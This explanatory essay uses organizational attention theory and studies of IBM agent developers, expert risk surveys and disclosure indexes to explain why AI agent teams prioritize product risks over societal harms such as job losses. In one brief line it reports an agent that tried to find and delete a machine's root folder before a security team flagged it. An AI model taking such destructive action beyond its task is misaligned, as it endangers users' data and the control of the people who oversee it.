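# How attention inside organizations decides which AI agent risks get worked on

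## How organizations come to notice some risks and miss others

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal with limited human direction. Companies sell agents that write software, process invoices or answer customers. The engineers, product managers and others who build and ship an agent (the agent team) cannot work on everything that might go wrong with it, so they spend time on some risks and not others. Organizational researchers have studied this kind of selection since the 1940s under the name "attention". The term covers how people notice and interpret issues and possible answers, and the time and effort they then spend on them.

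Suppose a team has an agent that answers support queries for other companies and can change the files in customers' accounts. The agent may call the wrong tool and delete a customer's files. As more companies buy it, many support workers may also lose their jobs over several years, a handful at each company. When the team meets every two weeks to plan its work, it will almost certainly discuss the risk of deleted files rather than the job losses, although the job losses are the larger harm by most measures.

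The deletion is a product risk, one that shows up in the agent's performance, security, adoption, legal compliance or revenue. The job losses are a diffuse societal harm, because they fall on many people outside the firm and are hard to trace to one product. These labels describe how a harm affects the firm, and one harm can need both. If the agent leaks support transcripts, the company faces angry clients and perhaps a fine, while the people in the transcripts face fraud or embarrassment that they may never connect with the leak. A team that logs the leak as a security bug, fixes it and closes the ticket has dealt only with the harm to the company. Job loss can also become a product risk, for instance when a large client's union refuses the agent and the company loses the sale.

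### The attention-based view

Herbert Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that people can keep in mind only some of their alternatives and only some of the consequences of their actions. Organizations cope by putting certain aspects of a situation in front of their administrators and leaving others out. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) developed this idea into a general theory that what a firm does depends on how it distributes its decision-makers' attention. Friesl, Brielmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based view*, count the theory among the most influential in strategy and organization research.

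Ocasio divides what people attend to into issues and answers. Issues are the categories of problem, opportunity and threat people have for making sense of their surroundings. Answers are the actions available to them, such as projects, routines and procedures. A team can therefore overlook a risk because it has no category for it, or because it has a category but doesn't know what to do. For the support jobs, the team may lack both a category and a response.

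The theory has three principles. The first, focus of attention, is that decision-makers attend to few issues and answers at any one time, and that what they do depends on which ones. Well-practised work is partly exempt from this limit. Ocasio gives the example of an experienced driver, who shifts gear without thinking about it. An engineer who has sorted a thousand crash reports can sort the next one in much the same way, but a question that is new to everyone on the team takes deliberate attention, which is scarce. Focus also makes people faster and more accurate at what they attend to, so a team that tried to watch every risk equally would probably handle the deleted files worse.

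Under the principle of situated attention, what people focus on depends more on their situation than on their character. Ocasio relies on field experiments on littering by Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and less still where a single piece of litter lay on otherwise clean ground, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. Applied to a firm, the principle implies that a product manager may worry about automation at home and never mention it in a planning meeting, where everything on the screen concerns the release. The experiments alone do not establish this, since they observed strangers in parks and parking garages, with no boss or deadline.

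The structural distribution of attention is the way a firm's rules, resources and relationships determine which issues, answers and people come together in which meetings and procedures. In Ocasio's reading of Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions at a large diversified American company, managers at the initiating, integrating and corporate stages each defined the situation differently and paid attention to different issues. An issue can be missed in such a system without anyone deciding to ignore it.

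### What an attention structure consists of

In Ocasio's account, an attention structure consists of the rules, roles, positions and resources that determine which issues reach which decision-makers.

The *rules of the game* are the formal and informal principles by which people in the firm interpret events, act and get ahead. One example is Microsoft in the mid-1990s. Bill Gates held that the company's biggest challenge was to be first to exploit each shift in the dominant computer technology, and IBM's misreading of the personal computer was a warning. With that rule in place, Microsoft responded rapidly to Netscape's early lead on the internet. A team building AI agents might follow a simpler rule, such as "ship before the competitor does".

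*Players* are people or groups with enough influence to steer what others attend to. They don't have to belong to the group making the decision. A chief executive, for example, usually shapes what the board's executive pay committee considers without sitting on it, while some of the committee's members have little influence. Ocasio lists possible players inside and outside the firm: managers, workers and their unions, active board members, major customers and suppliers, investors, analysts, consultants, and the business press. The support workers in the example would be hard to place on that list, because they are employed by the clients and have no relationship with the company that makes the agent.

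*Structural positions* are roles that define what their holders are responsible for and whom they deal with. A reliability engineer has a professional reason to care about deleted files, but few product teams have anyone with a similar reason to care about the labour market.

*Resources* are the people, technology, equipment and money a firm has. They affect attention because people tend to see answers already built into those resources as more valuable and legitimate than others. If a team already has a tool for restoring files, restoring files seems sensible to discuss.

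Together, these four parts determine how much value each issue has in different areas of the firm. They also direct decisions to particular meetings and procedures, and give people the interests and identities they bring to those decisions.

### One issue, from event to decision

Channels connect an organization's structure to its decisions. They are the meetings, reports, reviews, hotlines and other routes by which an issue reaches someone who can act on it. Ocasio stresses that each channel has a concrete place, time and procedure, which affect what people think about. For example, a committee tends to talk about production when it meets in a factory and is more likely to come up with something new when it meets off-site.

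Suppose the agent deletes the files at two in the morning.

1. The deletion is one stimulus among thousands in what Ocasio calls the environment of decision. Somebody has to notice it. The customer complains, and an alert fires.
2. The firm has a category waiting, "incident", and the category comes with a form, a severity scale and a set of instructions. Such artefacts keep an issue and its usual answers within reach.
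3. The form goes to the engineer on call, because that is what the position is for, and from there to Monday's meeting, where open incidents come first on the agenda.
4. The people present interpret the event. They might call it a permissions bug, or a sign that the agent should not have deletion rights at all. Which reading wins depends partly on who came and what else was competing for their time.
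5. They choose an answer, say a confirmation step before any deletion. In the theory this is an organizational move, a term that takes in plans as well as actions. Adopting a plan is a move, and carrying it out needs many more.
6. The move becomes part of the environment for later decisions. Next month there is a chart of blocked deletions, and somebody has to look at it.

No single event brings job losses to the team's attention. If a client cuts its support staff by a third, the team's data will probably show heavier use of the agent, which the team counts as success. The team has no form for reporting job losses and nobody assigned to receive such reports. An engineer who has read about job losses in a newspaper may bring them up in the last five minutes of a meeting, when the group needs an answer and has none ready. Ocasio allows that small differences in the timing, place or procedure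 of a channel, such as a meeting, can change what a firm does, so the same remark might have more effect at a yearly strategy day.

The example is invented. Ocasio presented the model behind it as a set of constructs and mechanisms rather than a full theory, and named its generality and abstraction as weaknesses. The model is most useful as a list of places to look for reasons an organization notices some risks and misses others.

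### Issue selling

The engineer with the newspaper article is doing what researchers call issue selling, in which people below the top of an organization try to get its leaders to notice an issue and act on it. Dutton and Ashford (1993), in *Selling Issues to Top Management*, treat it as central to explaining where top managers' time and attention go, and place it early in decision-making, before there is a proposal to vote on. They view the seller as someone exerting influence upwards, making a claim, and managing the impression they leave. Their article offers propositions for testing, and researchers have since studied which sellers succeed.

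The two bodies of work complement each other: issue selling begins with a person lower in the organization who wants something noticed, and the attention-based view describes the structure that affects whether it is. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Bansal, Kim and Wood recount a case from Claus Rerup's research in which that structure kept a warning from getting through. Plant managers and shop-floor employees at a major Danish pharmaceutical firm tried to alert senior managers that the company was breaking regulations. The senior managers were absorbed in a merger and its aftermath and did not take it in, and the company suffered substantial losses. This was clearly a product risk, so a link to revenue does not guarantee that senior managers will pay attention to a risk.

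Sellers can sometimes change the structure as well. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) describes a case study of the telecommunications company Ericsson before and after a large restructuring. People lower down revived some of the channels that the reorganization had disrupted, and built others by combining pieces of old channels with new elements. The original theory barely addressed how channels change from below.

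### Two objections: talk and scale

The main criticism of the theory came from its founder and two co-authors. In *Communication and attention dynamics*, Ocasio, Laamanen and Vaara (2018) argue that researchers had come to treat channels as "pipes and prisms" through which information flows. Researchers who see channels this way assume that an issue already exists and ask only whether it gets through. Ocasio and his co-authors propose that people also form issues through conversation, as they come to attend to the same thing and roughly agree on what it is.

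Vocabulary is the clearest example Ocasio and colleagues give. Earlier research on NASA examined how the words of managers and engineers shaped attention and inattention to safety before the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Ocasio and colleagues argue that having a word for something makes people more likely to think of it and more likely to mean the same thing when they discuss it, though they don't claim that people can't think of it without the word. Suppose a support team calls every query that an AI agent handles alone a "resolution". The team has a word for serving the customer but none for the hour of paid work that disappeared, so it is less likely to discuss the lost work.

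The criticism extends to power, which the theory in effect treated as fixed, although people gain and lose influence over an agenda by how they frame issues. This is a research programme based on selected earlier studies, and it doesn't measure how much talk matters compared with structure. It is still relevant to the common remedy of adding an item called "societal impact" to the agenda. The item creates a channel for the subject, but if everyone discusses it in the language of adoption and churn, the discussion may convey very little about societal impact.

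Bansal and colleagues object that attention researchers usually define an issue as something that members of an organization have recognized, which leaves no way to discuss the issues they miss. They propose defining issues by their consequences and asking why some go unnoticed. They argue that organizations miss processes whose scale in space and time falls outside their attention structures. Climate change is too large and slow for most organizations to notice, while local variations in poverty are too fine-grained. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks watched broad indicators such as house prices, which hid the growing number of mortgage defaults.

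An organization also can't assume that what it learns at one scale holds at another. Bansal and colleagues note that over metres and days, more predators mean fewer prey, but over kilometres and years the two populations rise and fall together because both depend on the same habitat. Similarly, a team working on AI agents sees individual client accounts. It may see a client move its support staff into other jobs, but that may not show what happens to support work once thousands of companies have bought agents.

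This is the closest the theory comes to addressing diffuse societal harm, but the argument is conceptual and its cases come from climate, finance and poverty. Even the wider definition counts something as an issue only if it has consequences for the organization. It therefore excludes harm that never affects the firm that helped cause it, as may well be the case with the support jobs.

### What research has shown so far

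In *The attention-based view*, Brielmaier and Friesl (2022) reviewed 173 articles that build on the theory, all from leading journals. The articles link differences in attention to differences in what firms do. Eggers and Kaplan, for instance, found that firms entered a new technology sooner when their chief executives gave it more attention. Other studies trace attention to organizational structure, the make-up of top management and industry conditions.

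The findings on displacement matter most for the two risks in the example. Desai found that organizations gave less attention to complaints about one issue when complaints about other issues emerged, according to Brielmaier and Friesl's summary. Piezunka and Dahlander found that organizations flooded with suggestions narrowed their attention to the familiar ones. In an eight-year field study of a healthcare merger, top managers' attention shifted from patient care to internal integration. Stevens and colleagues found that chief executives of for-profit social enterprises gave relatively less attention to social goals when their enterprises performed below their own targets.

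That last result suggests that societal harms lose attention soonest in firms that are performing badly. But it comes from companies that had already adopted social goals, and an agent team under commercial pressure may have none. Joseph and colleagues think that how organizations divide attention among several goals, some of them conflicting, still needs more research.

The evidence also has weaknesses. Much of it correlates features of whole organizations. Brielmaier and Friesl point out that when a study links diverse top management to attention and then to performance, a general change of direction in the firm could have produced both the diversity and the results. Few studies look at particular situations, such as board meetings, even though Ocasio's addition to earlier work was the idea of situated attention. Attention is also hard to measure. Ocasio and colleagues observe that researchers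 mostly infer it from official texts, above all letters to shareholders and board minutes, and less often from watching people meet and talk. Letters to shareholders show what executives want shareholders to read, which may differ from what the executives pay attention to. In 2024, Joseph and colleagues were still asking for better measures and for evidence of cause and effect.

They also ask whether AI will loosen the limit on attention that the theory assumes. The Academy of Management's August 2026 programme lists a symposium, *Organizational Attention in a Stimulating World*, on whether new technologies lower or even remove the limits on organizational attention. An agent team could have a model read every client's public statements and report each cut in support staff. But somebody would still have to ask for the report and find a meeting for it, and both depend on how the organization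 is structured.

In *Attentional engagement as practice*, Nicolini and Korica (2021) observed chief executives of large British healthcare organizations at work, after finding that earlier research was largely conceptual, quantitative or done after the event. The executives each had personal habits for picking up signals, filtering them and returning to what mattered. One said the fear behind these habits was having to ask afterwards, "how could this happen without me knowing?" The habits depended on the person and the organization, and Nicolini and Korica found no single best set. They also found that the executives were mostly unaware of the habits they relied on, and that these habits could become outdated or direct attention to the wrong things.

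## Finding out which risks an agent team works on

The chief executives in Nicolini and Korica's study were mostly unaware of the habits that directed their attention. Agent teams may be no better at describing theirs, so asking a team which risks it takes seriously gives only part of the answer. Its meeting agendas, its backlog (the list of tasks waiting to be done) and how its members spend their days show the rest. It helps to know first what other teams work on, and the most direct evidence of that comes from interviews at IBM.

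### How the IBM study worked

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All built agents for end users and had already done some work on their agent's risks. Seven worked on customer support agents, like the one in the running example. The others worked on products for IT, banking, sales, law and other fields.

Each developer first answered a questionnaire that listed eight principles, such as fairness, accountability, and performance and testing. Developers picked the three that concerned them most for their own product, then rated how relevant the risks under those three were. The risks came from the AI Risk Atlas, an existing catalogue, and the researchers sorted them by principle.

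The interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked when the team had last discussed a risk under each of the three principles. The researchers had drawn five risks at random from those the developer had rated as relevant. The developer ranked these by importance for the product and explained the choices at the top and bottom.

The last part was a bow-tie exercise, in which developers drew a diagram of one risk that their team had tried to reduce. They put the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then added preventive controls, which stop a cause from leading to the risk, and protective controls, which limit the damage afterwards. For the support agent that deletes files, a vague request is a cause and a confirmation step is a preventive control. A lost file is a consequence, and a backup is a protective control.

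Three researchers coded the transcripts and counted how many of the 35 developers mentioned each theme.

### What the developers raised and how they ranked it

The interviews produced ten main risks.

| Risk | What worried the developers | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Model inaccuracy | The agent gets a step wrong and builds on the mistake | 19 |
| Untraceable actions | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did or why | 16 |
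| Data leaks | The agent passes on proprietary or personal information | 14 |
| Damage to connected resources | The agent, or an attacker using it, harms tools and data | 10 |
| Policy violation | The agent breaks the rules its developers set | 8 |
| Poor reproducibility | The same request leads to different behaviour | 8 |
| Unclear accountability | Nobody can say who answers for an action | 8 |
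| Compounding errors | Failures add up across models, tools and agents | 7 |
| Compounding delay | Each extra component slows the agent down | 4 |
| Unauthorized use | An attacker gains control of the agent | 3 |

Some of these worries came from past incidents. One developer's agent had tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains every other folder on a machine, and the company's cybersecurity team flagged the attempt.

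Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put end users' privacy behind product risks, even though data leaks come third. The leaks that worried developers mostly involved company repositories and customer data. One developer prioritized the risk of exposing personal data to outside tools because "clients are always concerned" about it. Agents also need wide access to people's logs and personal data to do their work, but the developers did not treat that as a central concern.

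Developers explained their rankings mainly by what a risk would do to the product. Fourteen prioritized risks that would harm the quality of the agent's work, and 13 prioritized risks that would put users off. Twelve considered how bad a failure would be in live use. A developer whose agent answers questions about credit cards said that mistakes could cost users heavily. Eleven considered the penalties for breaking regulations, and nine considered business aims or clients' worries. Developers could give several reasons, so the groups overlap, and differences of one or two developers between groups mean little.

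Developers also considered how well prepared they were. They ranked a risk lower if they trusted the model and the tools around it, or if a fix looked easy, and higher if nobody knew how to reduce it. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data high because the agent could leak data in many unpredictable ways and the team did not fully understand how to prevent the leaks.

This result seems to conflict with Ocasio's point that people value answers already built into their resources, which suggests that a risk with a ready-made fix should get attention first. Both can be true, since a team may call leaks its most important risk and still spend the next two weeks on a bug it knows how to fix. The ranking exercise measured only importance, so it doesn't show how the teams spent their time.

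The most common obstacle to reducing a risk, described by 22 developers, was the engineering work that controls require, including upkeep after release. Fifteen said they had limited ownership of a risk, because another team had built the component or because they saw the matter as outside their job. One of them, a self-described "tech guy", said regulatory questions were "not really my concern". Twelve developers said controls made the agent less useful, ten said the work competed with business priorities, and nine said they lacked time.

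The bow-tie diagrams show how the teams had tried to reduce risks. Fifteen developers had made their agent more predictable, for example by giving it a fixed sequence of steps. Fourteen had added checks on its actions, 13 had made its behaviour more visible to users, and 11 had filtered the data going in or out. Many of these controls took away some of the freedom that made the product an agent. Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent, because many of the controls also ran on language models. None of the controls that Lee and colleagues describe deals with job losses, but the exercise was very unlikely to find one, because it covered only risks that a team had already tried to reduce.

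### How much this shows about job losses

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put product and business risks ahead of societal ones such as job displacement. Their interviews support this, though less directly than a ranking exercise might suggest.

The questionnaire placed job displacement under a single principle, "human, social and environmental wellbeing", which three of the 35 developers chose. According to the study's participant list, 24 chose performance and testing, and 18 chose privacy and security. Developers rated only the risks under their chosen principles, so the 32 who did not choose wellbeing could not rank job displacement. Two of the remaining three did not get to rank it either, because they had not rated it as relevant or because the random draw left it out.

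The one remaining developer, an engineer working on a customer support agent, appears to have ranked job displacement fourth out of five risks, below unauthorized use, redundant actions and a type of injection attack, and above the agent's effect on the environment. The study therefore contains one direct comparison between job losses and product risks.

The choice of principles is better evidence, because all 35 developers saw the wellbeing principle and could have picked it. Six of the seven who built customer support agents did not, although their products are an obvious place to expect effects on jobs. But each developer could pick only three principles, so those who left wellbeing out put others first and may still have thought it important.

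The sample also limits the findings. All the developers worked for IBM and had dealt with agent risks before. They were probably more alert to risk than most developers, so societal harms may get even less attention elsewhere. But the study may have attracted people who already took "risk" to mean security and reliability. IBM also had an internal AI ethics board. The researchers did not assess how well it covered agents, and some developers may have assumed that questions about jobs were the board's responsibility.

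The study was also not designed to test the attention-based view. Lee and colleagues used the Security and Privacy Acceptance Framework, which explains whether people take protective measures in terms of their awareness of a harm, their motivation to act and their ability to do so. This framework starts from the individual, whereas Ocasio starts from the structure around the individual. Lee and colleagues do write that wider harms "had few organizational entry points to surface", which resembles Ocasio's idea of a missing channel. But they did not sit in on meetings or read backlogs, so treating their results as evidence about attention structures is an interpretation.

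### What 272 experts rated as most severe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries a much broader question in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the other members' answers and reasons. This panel had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

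The experts estimated how much harm 24 risks would cause over the next five years. For each risk in their own field, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that both take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

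In the scenario where nothing changes, three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: AI systems with dangerous capabilities, competitive races between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. The estimated chance of a catastrophe varied more, from 21.5% for dangerous capabilities to 12.8% for false information.

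The risk of inequality and unemployment did not reach the top five, but it was one of only five risks for which the experts still saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe after pragmatic measures. Their average estimate was 11%.

The 11% figure needs careful interpretation, because only 66 of the experts listed this risk among their fields, and the risk combines job losses with inequality and worsening conditions at work. The threshold for a catastrophe is also set in money. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year losing their jobs for a year would meet it, even in a flourishing society. The panel's members were specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists often give higher odds to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The 11% is best read as a sign that these experts take the risk seriously and doubt that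 modest measures will remove it.

The experts also rated how responsible each actor was for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The rating combined an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. For nearly all the risks, the median was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI models and for "governance actors" such as governments and regulators. People who are affected by AI but don't use it mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

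In the written comments on unemployment, experts held different groups responsible. One argued that the duty to protect call centre workers falls on the call centres that adopt chatbots, not on the chatbots' makers. Another put much of the responsibility on cloud providers, because they favour large existing clients when allocating computing power. Saeri and colleagues add that risks like this one arise from market structure, and are more a matter for competition policy and labour protection than for developers' safety teams. An agent team that does no work on job losses could cite that argument in its defence.

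### Why the two rankings are not comparable

The IBM developers ranked risks by their importance for one product, while the Delphi experts estimated harm to the world. The same person could honestly put file deletion first in the IBM exercise and rate unemployment as far more severe in the Delphi study, so the difference between the results doesn't show that developers have their priorities wrong.

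The developers' list of risks also left out concentration of power, which was on the experts' list, and included redundant actions, which was not. Each developer ranked five risks, and the five varied from person to person. The experts scored each risk separately, with different groups scoring different risks. Because of these differences, neither set of results can be converted into the other.

Together, the studies show that a harm can worry many experts even though developers almost never choose to discuss it. A team can also use the Delphi list to check for harms it might otherwise miss, but not to decide how much time each one deserves.

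### What companies disclose and publish

Outsiders rarely get to interview a company's developers or read its backlog, so they have to rely on what it makes public. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, using public sources and corrections from the developers. Eight of the 45 concern safety:

- guardrails
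- sandboxing, which confines the agent to an isolated environment
- the types of risk the developer evaluated
- the results of internal safety tests
- testing by outsiders
- benchmark scores
- schemes for reporting security flaws
- known incidents

That makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Two-thirds of the safety entries for agents for businesses were empty, and the companies that make these agents treated safety mainly as compliance and data security. This fits the IBM interviews, where clients and regulators also featured prominently.

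None of the index's eight safety fields is specifically about jobs, so a company's careful study of how its agent affects employment would have no obvious place in it. The researchers wrote "none" when they had confirmed that something did not exist and "none found" when they could find no public information, so a company with a "none found" entry may still have done the work. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries.

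This edition describes the market on December 31, 2025, so details of individual agents may have changed. It follows a 2024 edition that covered more systems in less depth. The researchers found serious gaps in safety reporting both times.

Published research gives another partial view. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading AI companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among those institutions.

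About 4% of the companies' papers matched these searches, compared with 6% of the universities'. Of the 67 matching company papers, only eight were on misinformation and six on behavioural effects such as persuasion and flattery. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives and partly to a school of thought that focuses on existential risk from the models themselves.

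Keyword searches miss papers that use other words and pick up papers that have little to do with risk. Only 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. More importantly for the support workers in the running example, no group of keywords covered job losses. The nearest included "hiring" and "recruiting", which would mostly catch papers about using AI to select staff. The study therefore has no estimate of how much companies publish about unemployment. Strauss and colleagues cite one company project on the economy, Anthropic's Economic Index, which their keywords could easily have missed.

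The data also end before most of the recent research on agents was published. Staufer and colleagues found that more than twice as many papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. A company's researchers may also work far from its product teams, so a paper on persuasion from the research division is weak evidence of what the people building a support agent did last month.

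### Auditing one team

Someone with access to a team's records can examine its attention more directly. The procedure below is a proposal and has not been tested the way a published measure would have been. It applies Ocasio's definition of attention, which includes time and effort as well as noticing, to things an auditor can count.

1. Choose the period and the people. Six weeks is long enough to include several planning meetings. A shorter period may contain nothing but an incident or a launch.
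2. Write the list of risks before opening the records, and take part of it from outside the team. If a team has no word for job effects, a list made from its own tickets will have no row for them. The 24 Delphi risks are one source. Another is the wellbeing section of the IBM questionnaire, which covers human dignity, human agency, jobs and the environment.
3. Count the agenda items about each risk, using calendars and minutes. Note whether anyone left the meeting with a task.
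4. Count the backlog tickets opened for each risk. Note which of them have an owner and a date.
5. Estimate the person-days spent on each risk from time records or the history of changes to the code, then check the estimates with the people who did the work. Half-days are precise enough.
6. Ask a second person to classify a sample of the items without seeing the first person's answers. Where the two disagree, the category probably needs a clearer definition.

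Suppose four people work on the support agent for six weeks, a total of 120 person-days. They spend 90 on new features and other work and 30 on risk. The audit finds the following.

| Kind of risk | Agenda items | Tickets opened | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 7 | 13 | 14 |
| Security | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Compliance | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Running cost | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Job effects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
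| Total | 16 | 26 | 30 |

The team spends a quarter of its time on risk, which many managers would find respectable. All of that time goes to risks that threaten the product or the company's finances, and nearly half of it goes to reliability.

The last row shows why it is worth counting three things. An engineer raised job effects at the end of a planning meeting, and somebody opened a ticket to ask clients what had happened to their support staff. The ticket has no owner or date. The issue reached the team and stopped at the backlog, so the auditor knows where to start asking questions. An auditor who read only the minutes would think the team had begun work on the subject, and one who read only the time records would think nobody had mentioned it.

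Security, by contrast, appears on few agendas for the time the team spends on it, probably because the work is routine. The team knows how to review permissions and does it without much discussion.

### What the count misses

Some work protects both the company and the public. Suppose three of the nine security days went to masking customers' names in support transcripts. The table records those days as security, although the masking also protects the customers. An auditor who allows only one label per task will understate the team's work on harms to outsiders. A better method is to add a second label for who benefits and report the overlap, instead of counting the days twice.

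Work elsewhere in the company is missing too. A policy department or a group of economists may be studying job effects even if the agent team is not. The auditor should ask whether such work exists and whether any of it has reached the team. Staufer and colleagues distinguish between finding no work and confirming that there was none. The auditor should record "none found" until someone who would know has confirmed that there was none.

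Person-days measure effort, which can be a poor guide to effect. A product manager might decide in half an hour to stop advertising the agent as a replacement for staff, and that decision could matter more to support workers than ten days of testing, though it would barely show in the table. The auditor can partly make up for this by listing the main product decisions of the period and noting which harms the team discussed when making them.

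Records also leave out what people notice but never write down. The auditor can use a question from the IBM interviews, asking each member separately when the team last discussed a particular risk, and compare the answers with the minutes. If three people remember a conversation about job losses that no agenda mentions, the team has noticed the issue but has no regular place to discuss it. If nobody remembers the ticket, it probably had little effect on anyone.

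Finally, the table does not show how much time a team should spend on each risk. An 11% chance of catastrophe across the whole economy does not mean that a team of four should spend 11% of its time on unemployment. The right amount depends on what the team could change, and for some harms that may be very little. But a team that has never spent an hour considering a harm is unlikely to know whether it could change anything.

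## Working out why a societal harm is missing from a team's work

In the invented audit, the team behind the support agent opened one ticket about job effects and spent no time on it. Anyone who wants to change that should first find out why. If the team has already considered the work and turned it down, appointing an owner for the ticket will achieve little. Nor will a talk about unemployment do much if everyone agrees that it matters but nobody knows what to do.

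### Four explanations and their signs

A harm can be missing from a team's work for at least four reasons, and each tends to leave a different trace.

| Explanation | Sign | What the team lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the harm | It never appears on an agenda | Attention |
| Nobody owns it | People raise it and pass it on | Attention |
| The team weighed it and rejected it | There is a recorded decision | Incentive |
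| No usable remedy exists | The team looked for one and came back with nothing it could use | Ability |

A harm that nobody is assigned to work on counts as a problem of attention because nobody gives it time or effort. Four people can receive a message about job losses without any of them spending an afternoon on the problem.

Several explanations can apply in one company, as they did at IBM, where developers mentioned limited ownership, business priorities and difficult engineering. They also tend to come up in order, because somebody has to notice a harm before anyone can take it on, and a team rarely compares a harm with its other work unless someone argues for it. A team that appoints an owner may then find that everything else on its list takes priority, so it makes sense to repeat the diagnosis after each change.

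An auditor can misread why a harm is missing. People may keep it off the agenda because they have learned that raising it annoys the product director. The cause is incentives, but in the minutes it looks like inattention. The auditor can ask team members privately whether they had thought about the harm and, if so, why they never mentioned it. A team may also reject the work in an informal conversation and leave no record. "There's nothing we can do" is often a first reaction, so the auditor should ask what the team tried and how long it spent. If nobody looked for a remedy, the team has no grounds yet for saying that none exists.

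Asking people whether they care is less useful. Bansal and colleagues point out that organizations may fail to act on climate change even when individual managers and employees are well aware of it.

In the example, the auditor starts with the engineer who opened the ticket. She had sent her question to the account managers because they know the clients. They assumed it was the policy department's job, but that department has never heard of it, so nobody is responsible for addressing the harm. If the product manager had instead closed the ticket with the note "no client is asking for this", the team would have weighed the harm, however briefly, and the auditor would need to find out which targets the product manager has to meet.

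### An invented priority score

Suppose the team ranks its risk work with this formula:

priority = probability × loss × share of the loss that reaches the team's own targets ÷ engineer-days

The result is the expected loss to the team's own targets that one day of engineering would prevent. The figures below are invented.

| | Tool failure | Societal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
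| Loss | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Share reaching the team's targets | 1 | 0.01 |
| Engineer-days | 10 | 10 |
| Priority | 5,000 | 500 |

The tool failure is the agent deleting customers' files, and the company bears the whole loss. The societal harm is ten times as large, but only 1% of it reaches the company, perhaps through one cancelled contract, so it scores a tenth as much as the tool failure. If the team counted everyone's losses, the societal harm would score 50,000 and go to the top of the list.

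The two risks would tie if the firm bore 10% of the societal loss, or if the remedy took one day instead of ten. Someone who wants the team to act can therefore try to make the firm bear more of the loss or look for a quicker remedy.

The formula also assumes that ten days of work would remove the whole loss. A confirmation step might remove nearly all the loss from deleted files. But if ten days of work removed only a fifth of the harm to support workers, the score would fall from 500 to 100. So a low score can come from a weak incentive or a poor remedy, and the auditor needs the separate figures to tell which.

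### What the score leaves out

A harm that nobody has noticed has no score, because nobody has put it on the list or estimated its probability. The formula can describe a team that weighs a harm and rejects it, but it doesn't explain how a team comes to consider a harm in the first place.

The estimates also take time. An engineer can get the figures for deleted files from the incident log in a few minutes, but estimating lost support work might take five days of calls to clients. If the team adds those five days to the ten, the score falls to about 333, but the team can't calculate that until it has made the calls.

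An economist might reply that looking for missing harms takes effort, and that a team may be right not to make it. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, note a recent burst of economic research on inattention and quote Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that a wealth of information makes attention scarce. The economist's reply works for a harm the team already suspects, but less well for one it has no category for, since nobody can judge whether an unknown harm is worth looking into.

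If attention matters apart from incentives, a change in attention alone should change what the team does. Suppose the company gives an engineer half a day every two weeks to look into job effects, with a regular place on the agenda, and doesn't change the team's targets. The harm still scores 500 at first. But the engineer may find that several clients would prefer an agent that drafts replies for their staff to approve, and that this takes one day to set up. The harm would then score 5,000, the same as the tool failure. The incentive was already large enough for that remedy, but the team didn't know the remedy existed.

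Companies can also overlook losses that they bear themselves, as the Danish pharmaceutical firm did. Bansal and colleagues describe how Charles Prince, a former chief executive of Citigroup, told a congressional hearing in 2010 that the bank's management had not foreseen the financial crisis. A few investors did foresee it. Michael Burry read the prospectuses of more than 100 subprime mortgage bonds, and Steve Eisman sent staff to knock on doors in Miami neighbourhoods built with subprime loans, where they found many of the houses empty. Because the whole loss fell on the bank, this risk would have scored very high if anyone there had estimated it.

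The case doesn't fully separate attention from incentives, which may also have played a part. Burry and Eisman were investors who could profit from being right, while a banker with a yearly bonus might have had reasons not to look.

### Looking at the wrong scale

Bansal and colleagues use two terms to explain such failures. *Grain* is the smallest unit in which an organization observes something, and *extent* is the range over which it observes it. A metre stick has a grain of one millimetre and an extent of one metre. It works for measuring a chair, but its extent is too narrow for a farm and its grain is too coarse for a microchip. An organization is likely to miss an issue if its grain is too coarse, or its extent too narrow, to observe the process that produces the issue.

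The banks tracked risk in too little detail, because they watched house prices rather than individual loans. Insurers had the opposite problem with climate change. Their actuaries price risk for each customer from historical data, and contracts usually last 12 months. As extreme weather became more frequent, their models became less reliable, but a slow global trend is hard to see in one year of local claims.

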